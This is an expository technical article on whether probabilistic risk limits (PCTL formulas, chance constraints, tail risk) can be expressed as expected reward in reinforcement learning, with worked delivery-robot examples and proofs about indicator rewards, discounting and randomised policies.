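# Can Risk Limits Be Expressed as Expected Reward? Probabilistic Temporal Logic, Chance Constraints and Tail Risk

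## How risk limits and expected rewards judge a policy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer assigns numbers to the agent's actions and their results, and a learning algorithm looks for the behaviour with the highest average total. Much of the field takes for granted that any task can be expressed this way, an assumption called the reward hypothesis. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines the hypothesis as the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number.

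Safety requirements are often limits on risk. A city might demand that a delivery robot enter a pedestrian zone in no more than one run in a thousand. An insurer might demand that the average loss in the worst one per cent of cases stay below a given sum. These limits concern how outcomes are distributed over many runs, whereas expected reward is a single average over them. Whether a designer can express such a limit as a reward depends on the limit and on what counts as expressing it.

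### Decision processes, policies and runs

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

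A trajectory is one complete run: the sequence of states and actions that occurred, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its return is the discounted total

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is weighted by about 0.35. For a task that is sure to end, such as a single delivery, γ can equal 1, and the return is then the plain sum of the rewards.

A policy specifies the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, let the policy depend on the whole history of the run so far. A policy that depends only on the current state is stationary (or memoryless), and one that never randomises is deterministic. Fixing a policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain, which determines a probability distribution over runs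 and so the probability of events such as "the robot enters the zone". The expected reward J(π) of a policy π is the average return under that distribution, and its violation probability is the probability that a run breaks the rule at least once.

Both numbers come from the same distribution, but expected reward uses much less of it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, write J(π) as a sum over state-action pairs, where each pair's reward is multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy visits it. Expected reward therefore depends on the policy only through these visit counts. Rescaled to sum to 1, the counts form the policy's occupation measure. Xia, Liu and Lisser (2023), in *Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence*, cite a standard result that policies with memory produce exactly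 the same set of occupation measures as stationary ones. So for every policy with memory, some stationary policy earns the same expected reward, whatever the reward function.

Two policies can have the same expected reward but different probabilities of breaking a rule. Suppose a robot passes two road crossings in turn, and at each it can either wait for the light or cross on red. One policy tosses a fair coin once at the start, then crosses on red at both crossings or at neither. Another policy tosses a new coin at each crossing. Under both policies, the robot crosses on red at each crossing in half of all runs, so any reward attached to states and actions has the same average. But the first policy breaks the rule "never cross on red" in half of all runs, while the second breaks it in three quarters of them.

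The reward in this comparison is a Markov reward, a number the agent receives at each step that depends only on the current state and action. A trajectory-level reward assigns a number to the whole run and may depend on everything in it. Markov rewards are a special case, in which the number for the run is the discounted sum of the rewards at each step. Abel and colleagues consider only Markov rewards, which are standard in reinforcement learning. They doubt that an agent can learn from rewards for arbitrary histories, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

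### A robot with two routes

For example, a robot must carry a parcel from a depot to a customer. The fast route has an expected reward of 10 but runs beside a pedestrian zone, which the robot enters in one run out of a hundred. The slow route has an expected reward of 8 and avoids the zone entirely. The reward measures only the value of the delivery, with no deduction for entering the zone. The norm is that the probability of entering the zone must be at most 0.001.

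The fast route has the higher expected reward, but the norm rules it out because its violation probability is ten times the limit. The norm allows the slow route. The robot can also use a mixture of the two policies, tossing a weighted coin at the start to decide which one to follow. If the coin picks the fast route with probability p, the expected reward is 8 + 2p and the violation probability is 0.01p, so the norm allows every mixture with p up to 0.1.

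| Policy | Expected reward | Violation probability | Within the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow route | 8 | 0 | yes |
| Mixture, p = 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.001 | yes, exactly at the limit |
| Mixture, p = 0.5 | 9 | 0.005 | no |
| Fast route | 10 | 0.01 | no |

The acceptable policies thus include a continuous range of mixtures, and the best-paid policy among them is a randomised one.

### The limit as a formula

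Computer scientists write requirements of this kind in probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL for short, whose syntax Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, credits to a 1994 publication by Hansson and Jonsson. The logic has two sorts of formula. A state formula is true or false at a state, and a path formula is true or false of a single run. With Φ for state formulas and φ for path formulas, a compact version of the grammar is:

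Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P≥q [ φ ]

φ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ | Φ U≤k Φ

Here a is a label that some states carry, such as "zone", while ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". X Φ is true of a run if Φ holds in the next state. Φ₁ U Φ₂ ("until") is true of a run if Φ₂ holds at some point and Φ₁ holds in every state before it. The bounded version Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂ also requires Φ₂ to hold within k steps. The two abbreviations used most in practice are F Φ ("eventually"), which stands for true U Φ, and G Φ ("always"), which is true of a run if Φ holds in every state. Both have bounded versions.

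The operator P turns a path formula φ into a state formula, P≥q [ φ ], which is true at a state if the runs that start there satisfy φ with probability at least q. Upper limits and strict inequalities can be expressed using negation. Because P≥q [ φ ] is a state formula, it can appear inside another path formula, which makes it possible to limit the probability that another probability limit holds.

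If no delivery lasts longer than 200 steps, the robot's norm becomes

P≤0.001 [ F≤200 zone ]

This means that the probability that the robot enters the zone within 200 steps is at most 0.001. An equivalent formula is P≥0.999 [ G≤200 ¬zone ], which means that the robot stays out of the zone for 200 steps with probability at least 0.999. Engineers use the same pattern for other systems. For example, *Property specification*, part of the manual for PRISM, a program that checks such formulas automatically, includes a formula meaning that the probability of more than five errors within the first 100 time units is below 0.1.

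Whether a P formula is true in a decision process depends on the policy that picks the actions. According to PRISM's *The P operator*, the program counts the formula as true only if the bound holds for all possible policies. The robot's formula is then false at the depot, because the fast route is an available policy and its violation probability is 0.01. A designer looking for an acceptable policy instead needs to judge one policy at a time, by fixing it, forming its Markov chain and evaluating the formula there. Ohlmann and colleagues take this approach and use the same policy for every P in the formula. Under this approach, the slow route satisfies the robot's formula and the fast route does not.

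### Chance constraints and tail risk

A chance constraint is a requirement that a stated event have at most, or at least, a stated probability. The robot's formula is one example. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study a version for accumulated costs:

Pr( c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + … ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ

The function c gives the cost of each step, d is the budget for a run, and δ is the highest allowed probability of exceeding that budget. The robot's norm has this form if each step in the zone costs 1, every other step costs 0, d = 0 and δ = 0.001, because the total stays at zero only on runs that never enter the zone.

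Research on safe reinforcement learning more often limits the expected cost, using a model called a constrained Markov decision process. Lu and Yi object that a limit on the average may leave rare, very costly runs unchecked. Suppose one policy costs 1 in one run out of a hundred and nothing otherwise, while another costs 0.01 in every run. Both have an average cost of 0.01, but the first exceeds a budget of 0.5 per run with probability 0.01 and the second never does. The objection is strongest when costs vary in size. If the cost is 1 when a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, the expected cost equals the probability of a violation.

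The term "chance constraint" has a second meaning, and both meanings appear under the name "chance-constrained Markov decision process". Lu and Yi take the probability over runs in an environment with fixed transition probabilities, while Xia and colleagues take it over unknown parameters of the model. Xia and colleagues treat the rewards as random and require a policy's expected performance, which is already averaged over runs, to reach a set level with high probability. They cite work by Delage and Mannor that also covers random transition probabilities.

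This difference can change whether a policy is acceptable. Suppose the robot's engineers are 95 per cent confident that a new route has a violation probability of 0.0005, but see a 5 per cent chance that the true figure is 0.02. The route would satisfy a constraint over model parameters that required 90 per cent confidence that the violation probability is below 0.001. But the overall probability that a run enters the zone is 0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.0015. The route therefore fails the robot's norm, which, like the PCTL formula, limits the probability over runs.

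Two other measures, both from finance, describe how large bad outcomes are. The value at risk (VaR) is the lowest cost level that a run exceeds with no more than a chosen probability. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), or expected shortfall, is the average cost in the worst chosen fraction of runs.

### Three senses of "express"

In the weakest sense, a reward expresses the robot's norm if a policy that maximises the reward complies with the norm. Such a reward nearly always exists. Skalse and Abate point out that every deterministic stationary policy is optimal under some Markov reward. The designer can give a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it takes any other. The policy then has an expected reward of 0, and any policy that departs from it with positive probability has a lower expected reward.

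For the robot, the recipe assigns a reward of 0 to the slow route and −1 to the fast one. The robot therefore takes the slow route, which satisfies the norm. But the designer had to work out beforehand that the slow route complies, and the limit of 0.001 does not appear in the reward. Skalse and Abate call the problem under this definition "rather trivial". Their guarantee also covers only deterministic policies, so it does not apply to the mixture with p = 0.1, the most rewarding policy that the norm allows.

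A reward can express a norm in three more demanding senses. It measures the norm if there is a threshold that the expected reward J(π) reaches if and only if π complies. It selects for the norm if the policies that maximise J are exactly the compliant ones. It ranks according to the norm if J puts all policies in the correct order, including the non-compliant ones.

Abel and colleagues study close counterparts of all three, though only for deterministic policies. One kind of task they consider is a set of acceptable policies. A reward can capture it by ranking every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one, which corresponds to measuring, or by making the acceptable policies exactly the optimal ones, which corresponds to selecting. Another kind of task is an ordering of policies. A reward that selects a set also measures it, because the maximum can serve as the threshold. They prove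 that some sets can be measured but not selected, using an environment with two states and two actions in each. Of its four deterministic policies, all are acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. If the three acceptable policies are all optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, and the bad policy is optimal too, so no Markov reward can select this set. A reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second does measure it. If a run passes through each state once, the acceptable policies earn 2, 1 and 1, and the bad one earns 0. Limits on total risk can have this structure, for instance when either of two shortcuts is tolerable alone but taking both is too dangerous.

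A claim that rewards cannot express some norm may therefore be true in one sense and false in another, and comparisons between formalisms can confuse these senses. Miura, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), shows that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. By Skalse and Abate's account, Miura says a constrained process expresses a task when the acceptable policies are exactly those that meet the constraints, and a single reward expresses it when they are exactly the optimal ones. Under these definitions, constrained processes are strictly more expressive. Some of that advantage must come from the change of criterion, since the four-policy example shows that a single reward captures more sets when policies need only meet a threshold instead of achieving the maximum.

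A norm alone does not fully rank policies, because its formula is either true or false of each one and so only sorts them into two classes. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes a similar limitation of linear temporal logic, a logic of path properties without probabilities. For deterministic policies in deterministic environments, it can only divide policies into two categories, so it cannot order three or more. One way to complete the order is to rank policies by violation probability alone, which puts the slow route first, followed by the mixtures with p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 and then the fast route. Skalse and Abate define another order, in which policies that miss the constraint are ranked by how nearly they meet it and policies that meet it are ranked by reward. If the constraint is on violation probability, the mixture with p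 = 0.1 moves ahead of the slow route, and the other two keep their places.

Skalse and Abate nonetheless treat ranking as the right standard. They argue that a learning algorithm seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. This is a good argument for rewards used in training, but it applies less to an inspector deciding whether a finished robot may go out on the street. The inspector needs only a threshold that separates compliant policies from the rest.

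## When the probability of a violation is itself an expected reward

A threshold on expected reward can express one large class of risk limits exactly. The indicator of an event equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so its average over many runs is the fraction of runs in which the event happens. The probability of an event is therefore the expected value of its indicator. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, a set of test tasks for agents that follow logical formulas, write this for a policy π and a path formula φ as

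Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[ 1(τ ⊨ φ) ]

where τ is a run under π, the symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and 1(τ ⊨ φ) is 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise.

The indicator is a trajectory-level reward. Suppose the designer assigns −1 to every run that breaks the rule and 0 to every other run. A policy's expected reward J(π) is then minus its violation probability, and a limit of one in a thousand becomes the requirement J(π) ≥ −0.001. For the delivery robot, the slow route and the mixture with p = 0.1 reach this threshold, while the mixture with p = 0.5 and the fast route fall below it. The identity holds for every probability distribution over runs, including those produced by randomised policies and policies with memory. Expected reward therefore shows whether a policy meets the norm and ranks all policies by violation probability, but maximising it favours the lowest-risk policies over others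 that also comply.

Each indicator handles one probability limit. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, give the example of an office robot that must fetch and deliver coffee with probability at least 0.9 and avoid a decoration with probability at least 0.9. In general, no single expected reward can express both limits. Suppose a hasty policy always delivers the coffee but avoids the decoration in only 80 per cent of runs, while a timid policy always avoids the decoration but delivers the coffee in only 80 per cent. Each policy violates one limit, so the expected reward of each would have to be below the threshold. A policy that chooses between the two with equal probability before each run achieves 90 per cent on both tasks, so it meets both limits. But its expected reward is the average of the other two, which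 is also below the threshold. The designer therefore needs two rewards, each with its own threshold.

### Building the reward step by step

Most learning algorithms are designed for a Markov reward, but the indicator depends on the whole run. The standard fix is to add the relevant part of the history to the state. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) do this for formulas about finite runs in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*.

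The designer first turns the path formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the run's labels one at a time. When the automaton is in state m and the environment moves to a state s′ with labels L(s′), the automaton moves to state δ(m, L(s′)), where δ is a fixed table. If the rule is one that a run can break at a definite moment, the automaton has a "violated" state that it never leaves.

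The next step is to run the automaton alongside the environment. The states of this product are pairs (s, m), and the agent sees both parts. On each move from (s, m) to (s′, m′), the designer pays

r = 1 if m′ is "violated" and m is not, and r = 0 otherwise.

The reward of 1 for entering "violated" depends on the next state, but averaging it over the possible next states gives an ordinary Markov reward on the product with the same expected total. A run enters "violated" at most once, so its undiscounted total is 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and the expected total equals the violation probability. If the agent maximises reward, the designer uses −1 instead of 1.

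Adalat and colleagues assign the reward at the end of the episode, based on the automaton's final state, and prove the same equality between expected reward and probability. They note that building the automaton can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length, but that existing tools need only milliseconds for the simple formulas common in practice.

The rule "never enter the zone after the alarm" is written G (alarm → G ¬zone), where the arrow means "if … then". Its automaton starts in a state called "quiet" and moves to "alarmed" when the alarm sounds. From "alarmed" it moves to "violated" as soon as the robot is in the zone. If the robot is already in the zone when the alarm sounds, the automaton moves directly from "quiet" to "violated". The environment's state shows where the robot is now, so the automaton only has to record whether the alarm has sounded. The "violated" state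 prevents the reward from being given twice, so the designer can leave it out if the run stops at the first violation.

Without that bit, no Markov reward on the original states can measure the probability of breaking the rule. Suppose the alarm sounds in half of all runs before the robot reaches a junction, and the junction is the same state whether or not it has sounded. One policy drives through the zone exactly when the alarm has stayed silent, and another does so exactly when it has sounded. Both policies have the same expected visit counts, so they earn the same expected total under every such reward, although the first never breaks the rule and the second breaks it in half of its runs. In the product, the junction splits into a quiet junction and an alarmed one, and only entering the zone from the alarmed junction earns a reward of 1. The expected totals are then 0 and 0.5, which are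 the two policies' probabilities of breaking the rule.

The same method separates the two road-crossing policies discussed earlier, one of which tosses a coin once and the other at each crossing. With one bit that records whether the robot has already crossed on red, their expected totals become 0.5 and 0.75, equal to their violation probabilities.

An inspector can check a finished policy by estimating the expected total from test runs. Adalat and colleagues separate this check from training. When the norm is an upper limit on a probability, the agent learns to make that probability as low as possible, and they then compute confidence intervals from fresh runs to see whether the threshold holds. Confirming a limit of one in a thousand takes many runs. If the true violation probability were 0.001, an inspector would still have a 5 per cent chance of seeing no violation in about 3,000 independent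 runs.

### Discounting makes late violations look small

Expected reward equals the probability of a violation only if the discount factor γ is 1. With a smaller γ, a run whose first violation comes at step k contributes γᵏ instead of 1. For example, with γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to first break the rule at step 688 scores 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or about 0.00099, and so meets a one-in-a-thousand limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) points out the same effect of discounting on the probability of reaching a target.

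Discounting can also reverse the order of two policies. A policy that breaks the rule with probability 0.002 at step 10, and never at any other step, has a discounted score of about 0.0018. By this score it ranks as worse than the policy that is certain to break the rule at step 688, although it is 500 times less likely to break the rule.

A discounted score can never exceed the true probability, so a discounted test of an upper limit accepts every compliant policy but may also accept non-compliant ones. For a lower limit, such as "deliver the parcel with probability at least 0.9", the discounted test may reject a policy that delivers reliably but late.

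If no run lasts longer than H steps, the designer can correct for the error with a stricter threshold. Every violation then counts for at least γᴴ, so a discounted score of at most 0.001 × γᴴ guarantees a violation probability of at most 0.001. For the robot's 200 steps and γ = 0.99, the stricter threshold is about 0.00013. This test rejects some compliant policies, especially those whose rare violations come early. The discounted score gives the exact violation probability in one special case, when each run has a 1 per cent chance of ending before each further step and γ is the 0.99 chance that it continues.

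Dropping the discount makes learning harder. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, study Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each state and action and repeatedly adjusts it towards the value of the next state. The usual proof that these estimates converge relies on the discount factor to shrink the error at each update, so it fails when γ = 1. The equations for the best achievable probability may also have several solutions. Suppose a robot can either wait, which leaves it where it is, or go, which reaches the customer with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends the run. The value V of its position must satisfy V = max(V, 0.5), and every number from 0.5 to 1 does.

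Chang and Bansal avoid this problem by assuming that the agent cannot remain forever in any set of states before the run ends. Their algorithm, Quasar, fixes the value at 1 for target states and 0 for all other final states, and uses no discount. They prove that its estimates converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, using the expected time to the end of the run in place of the discount factor. The result applies to a safety rule if the target is "the run has ended without a violation". If the agent could remain forever in some sets of states, the designer first has to merge each such set into a single state.

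### An expected number of violations is not a probability

Designers often attach a penalty of 1 to every violation, so the expected total is the average number of violations per episode. Suppose that one episode out of 10,000 contains fifty violations and the others contain none. The probability that an episode contains a violation is 1/10,000, or 0.0001, which is well within a limit of 0.001. But the expected count is 50/10,000, or 0.005, which is five times the limit.

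Markov's inequality determines which test implies the other. Let N be the number of violations in a run. N is at least 1 whenever a violation occurs and is never negative, so it is never smaller than the indicator. Taking averages gives

Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

A policy whose expected number of violations is at most 0.001 therefore has a violation probability of at most 0.001. The converse is false, as the case with fifty violations shows. If no run can contain more than M violations, then E[N] is at most M × Pr(N ≥ 1), so the expected count can exceed the probability by a factor of up to M.

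The count test is thus a safe substitute, though it may reject acceptable policies. It also helps during training, because a penalty for every step in the zone gives a robot that has already entered a reason to leave. Under the indicator reward, that robot loses nothing more by staying or coming back, because only the first entry counts. A designer who cares how long the intrusion lasts should keep the per-step penalty, but should recognise that the norm then limits average harm. Many constrained decision processes use a discounted count. Discounting lowers the score and repeated violations raise it, so neither passing nor failing the test shows whether the violation probability is within the limit.

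### Formulas that no finite run settles

The construction so far needs a definite step at which to assign the reward. A run breaks "never enter the zone" or satisfies "eventually reach the customer" at a particular step, and nothing later can change that. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses the standard names for these kinds of linear temporal logic (LTL) formula, calling the first "safety" and the second "guarantee". A formula is finitary if a fixed number of steps settles it either way, as with the robot's 200-step rule.

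Other formulas have no such moment. One task in Guo and colleagues' benchmark requires a robot to visit a blue and a green region infinitely often and never to enter a yellow or magenta one. However often the robot has visited the blue region, and however long it has been away, it may still return infinitely often or never again. The indicator identity still holds, but the designer cannot compute the indicator after any finite number of steps. Giving a reward of 1 for every visit does not help either. If a policy makes the robot patrol both regions forever with probability 0.001 and otherwise break down at once, the expected total reward is infinite, although the policy satisfies the formula with a probability of only 0.001.

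*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes an approximate solution. Whenever the automaton reaches one of the states that it must visit infinitely often, the simulator ends the run with a small probability 1 − λ, and the agent tries to maximize the probability of such an ending. A run that would visit these states infinitely often is certain to end this way eventually. With λ = 0.999, a run that would make five visits ends this way with probability about 0.005, but one that would make 5,000 visits and then stop does so with probability above 0.99, even though it also violates the formula. A larger λ reduces the error, and for every environment some λ is large enough that the policies that maximize the probability of such an ending also maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. The required λ depends on the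 transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

### Translating temporal logic into reward

Alur and colleagues therefore ask whether a designer can choose the reward before knowing the transition probabilities. They call a translation optimality-preserving if, whatever those probabilities are, every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. This requirement concerns only the best policies, so a translation can meet it without providing a threshold on expected reward that tests whether a policy stays within a risk limit.

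For discounted reward, the answer is no, even for "eventually reach the target" and "always stay safe". The proof uses a choice between a quick, uncertain action and a slow, certain one. Suppose the quick action reaches the target at the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails permanently. The slow action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the target with probability 0.001 at each step, and so eventually reaches it with probability 1. If the reward is 1 on arrival and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the quick action is worth about 0.89 and the slow one about 0.09, so the agent chooses the action that is less likely to succeed. Raising γ to 0.9999 makes the slow action worth slightly more, about 0.91 compared with 0.90. But if the chance of leaving the waiting state is 0.00001 per step, the slow action is again worth only about 0.09. For every discount factor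 below 1, some transition probabilities produce the wrong choice. Alur and colleagues prove that no other discounted reward avoids the problem, even if it depends on the entire history.

Long-run average reward can express both formulas if the reward may use memory. A reward machine, which is a finite automaton whose state helps determine the reward, provides that memory. For "eventually reach the target", it gives a reward of 0 at each step until the robot arrives and 1 at every step from then on. The long-run average is 1 on runs that reach the target and 0 on all others, so its expected value equals the probability of reaching the target under every policy. This translation can therefore express a limit on that probability, as well as preserving the best policies.

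A requirement that something happen infinitely often is harder to express as expected reward. Suppose a robot must visit its charger infinitely often, and a reward machine gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot spends there. A policy that visits once every 1,000 steps forever satisfies the requirement with probability 1 and has an average reward of 0.001. Under another policy, the robot breaks down at the start with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays at the charger. This policy has a higher average reward, 0.9, but satisfies the requirement with probability only 0.9. Alur and colleagues prove that every reward machine that takes only state labels as input fails in some environment. They leave open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could succeed.

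Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, show that the probability of a violation can be expressed as an expected reward. They first prove that the reward needs memory, using the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward has no memory, a car that visits once and then circles elsewhere forever gets the same long-run average reward as one that never visits, because a single visit doesn't affect an infinite average. Any memoryless reward that makes the first policy optimal therefore makes the second optimal too.

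Their reward machine keeps track of the formula's automaton and every transition the agent has seen so far. The designer's program uses this record to identify sets of states in which the agent could circulate forever while satisfying the formula, and it fixes one action for each state in such a set. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent takes the fixed actions and 0 after it deviates, until the agent discovers a new transition. Rewarding the agent just for being in the set would not be enough, because it might stay in one part of the set and never visit the charger. The drawback of this translation is that the machine can be exponentially large.

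Le and colleagues prove that a policy's average reward is at most its probability of satisfying the formula, so an average of 0.999 guarantees a probability of at least 0.999. But a policy that visits the charger forever by a route other than the fixed one may score 0. Their translation preserves the best policies and gives a safe test for a lower limit on probability, but a policy can fail the test and still meet the limit.

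Other comparisons rate reward machines as less expressive because they make different assumptions about rewards. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) states that reward machines can express only finite-horizon properties and are strictly weaker than linear temporal logic. That is true of a machine that accepts or rejects a finite run, but a machine with the same finite memory can express more when its rewards are averaged over an infinite run. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* finds that linear temporal logic, reward machines and long-run average reward can each express a task that the others cannot. It compares complete rankings of policies and considers average reward only without memory, so its finding is compatible with the translation by Le and colleagues.

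### What an agent can learn about such formulas

An unbounded formula can be hard to learn even when it has been translated correctly. Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee that it will probably find a nearly optimal policy within a number of samples fixed in advance if and only if the formula is finitary. Their argument uses two environments. In each, one action leads to the goal with a small probability p at each step, and the other leads to a dead end with the same probability. The two actions swap roles between the environments, so until one of these rare moves happens, the agent can only guess which action is which. If p is one in a million, 10,000 attempts have only about a 1 per cent chance of producing such a move, and for any larger number of attempts, a small enough p keeps the chance that low. Alur and colleagues independently proved the same impossibility for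 safety formulas.

Later work guarantees only that the agent eventually finds the best policy. Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1, and prove that from some stage on the resulting policies are optimal for the average reward. Palasamudram and colleagues do not use rewards. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, estimates a model of the environment and computes a policy from it. The assumption eventually becomes true, and with probability 1 only finitely many stages give a suboptimal policy. They describe the earlier result as convergence in value only, but Le and colleagues also prove that there is a last suboptimal stage. The newer analysis describes when that stage comes, based on the smallest transition probability and the gap between the best policies and the next best.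 A designer knows neither quantity, so cannot use either result to decide when to stop training.

A deadline removes much of the difficulty. If an action thought to be safe has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a violation at each step, a robot that repeats it forever will break the rule with probability 1. Over 200 steps, the probability is about 0.0002, which is within the robot's limit.

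## Why no reward is maximised by exactly the acceptable policies

For most limits on a probability, no reward is maximised by exactly the policies that meet the limit. A threshold on expected reward can separate the policies that meet a risk limit from those that break it, but a learning agent looks for the highest expected reward. A designer might therefore want a reward that exactly the acceptable policies maximise. With such a reward, the agent could settle on any acceptable policy, and the choice among them could depend on other considerations, such as energy use.

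### The proof

Let V(π) be the violation probability of a policy π and let ε be the limit, so π is acceptable if V(π) ≤ ε. Suppose the agent has a policy A with V(A) < ε and a policy B with V(B) > ε. Let M(p) be the mixture that follows B with probability p and A otherwise.

A fraction p of the mixture's runs come from B and the rest come from A. Any average over the mixture's runs is therefore a weighted average of the results for A and B:

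V(M(p)) = (1 − p)V(A) + pV(B)

J(M(p)) = (1 − p)J(A) + pJ(B)

By the equation for V, the mixture is acceptable for every p up to

q = (ε − V(A)) / (V(B) − V(A)),

which is more than 0 and less than 1. Now suppose that every acceptable policy maximises J, and call the maximum J*. Both A and M(q) are acceptable, so both have an expected reward of J*. Putting these values into the equation for J gives

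J* = (1 − q)J* + qJ(B).

Since q is not zero, J(B) must equal J*, so the unacceptable policy B also maximises the reward. Any reward that makes all the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes some unacceptable ones optimal too.

For the delivery robot, A is the slow route, B is the fast route and q is 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. Suppose some reward gives the slow route an average of a and the fast route an average of b. A mixture that takes the fast route with probability p then has an average reward of a + (b − a)p. This is highest only at p = 0 if b is less than a, highest only at p = 1 if b is greater than a, and the same for every p if the two are equal. The acceptable values of p run from 0 to 0.1, and in none of these cases are they exactly the values that maximise the reward.

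To make the robot comply, the designer has to make b less than a. The robot then never takes the fast route, although the norm allows it in one delivery out of ten. If a equals b, the mixture with p = 0.1 is optimal, but so is taking the fast route every time. A fixed penalty for violations changes a and b, but the expected reward is still linear in p.

### How far the proof reaches

The proof uses only the fact that J is an average over runs, so it covers every trajectory-level reward with a finite average, however the reward depends on the run. Adding memory to the state can turn a violation probability into the expected total of a Markov reward, but it cannot make exactly the acceptable policies optimal.

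The proof also assumes that the agent can follow mixtures. This is a weak assumption if policies may randomise and depend on the history. An agent that cannot remember the result of a coin toss can still reproduce the mixture's distribution over runs by choosing each action with the probability the mixture would give it after the same history. The robot only needs to make one random choice, at the depot.

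There is an exception when the limit equals the lowest attainable violation probability. No policy then falls below the limit, so the acceptable policies are the safest ones. The indicator reward, which is −1 for each run that breaks the rule, is maximised by exactly these policies. The rule "never enter the zone" is an example if some route avoids the zone entirely. There is also an exception when every policy meets the limit, because a constant reward makes them all optimal.

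Whether a norm falls under the exception depends on the environment. If road works forced every route past the zone and the safest had a violation probability of 0.001, a reward could select exactly the policies that the robot's norm accepts. If the safest route had a violation probability of 0.0002, the norm would allow some risk beyond that minimum, and the proof would apply again.

For Markov rewards, Skalse and Abate describe which sets of policies a reward can make optimal. If we ignore states that the agent never reaches, each state has a list of permitted actions, and a policy is optimal if and only if it chooses only from these lists. A list can determine whether the robot may take the fast route from the depot, but not how often. No Markov reward can therefore make "play rock, paper, and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if that policy is optimal,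 so is playing rock every time.

### Agents that cannot randomise

Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, which rules out the mixtures used in the proof. The robot then has just two policies, and a reward can select the acceptable one. But Abel and colleagues prove that even without randomisation, some sets of acceptable policies, some orderings of policies and some orderings of runs cannot be expressed by any Markov reward.

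Their main example has two states with two actions in each, and a policy is acceptable if it chooses each action in exactly one state. Suppose, for instance, that an operator sets two valves in turn, and that an accident happens if both are open or both are shut. The two acceptable policies are open–shut and shut–open. If a run passes through each state once, the rewards satisfy

J(open, shut) + J(shut, open) = J(open, open) + J(shut, shut),

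because both sides contain the same four rewards. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can even separate the two groups with a threshold. Abel and colleagues show that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor does not help. They find the same problem in a grid world where the task is to always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward places all four above every policy that changes direction.

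*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* gives a general test for deterministic policies. A Markov reward with a threshold can separate the acceptable policies from the others if and only if no weighted average of the acceptable policies' visit counts equals a weighted average of the others' counts. The valves fail this test because an even mixture of open–shut and shut–open opens each valve half the time, and so does an even mixture of open–open and shut–shut.

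Memory solves the problem with the valves. If the state records the position of the first valve, the designer can give a reward of −1 for setting the second valve to the same position and 0 otherwise. The policies that avoid the accident are then exactly the optimal ones. Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that their negative results depend on the Markov restriction, and reply that rewards for histories raise the question of whether the state space must change too, and that Markov rewards are the natural ones to study once the environment is fixed. Memory is not enough, however, for a robot that may randomise and has a risk limit of 0.001.

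Another of their examples cannot arise from a risk limit. In it, an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. The two policies have the same expected reward under every reward function, but they also have the same violation probability, so a limit on that probability would accept both or reject both.

### Finding out whether a reward exists

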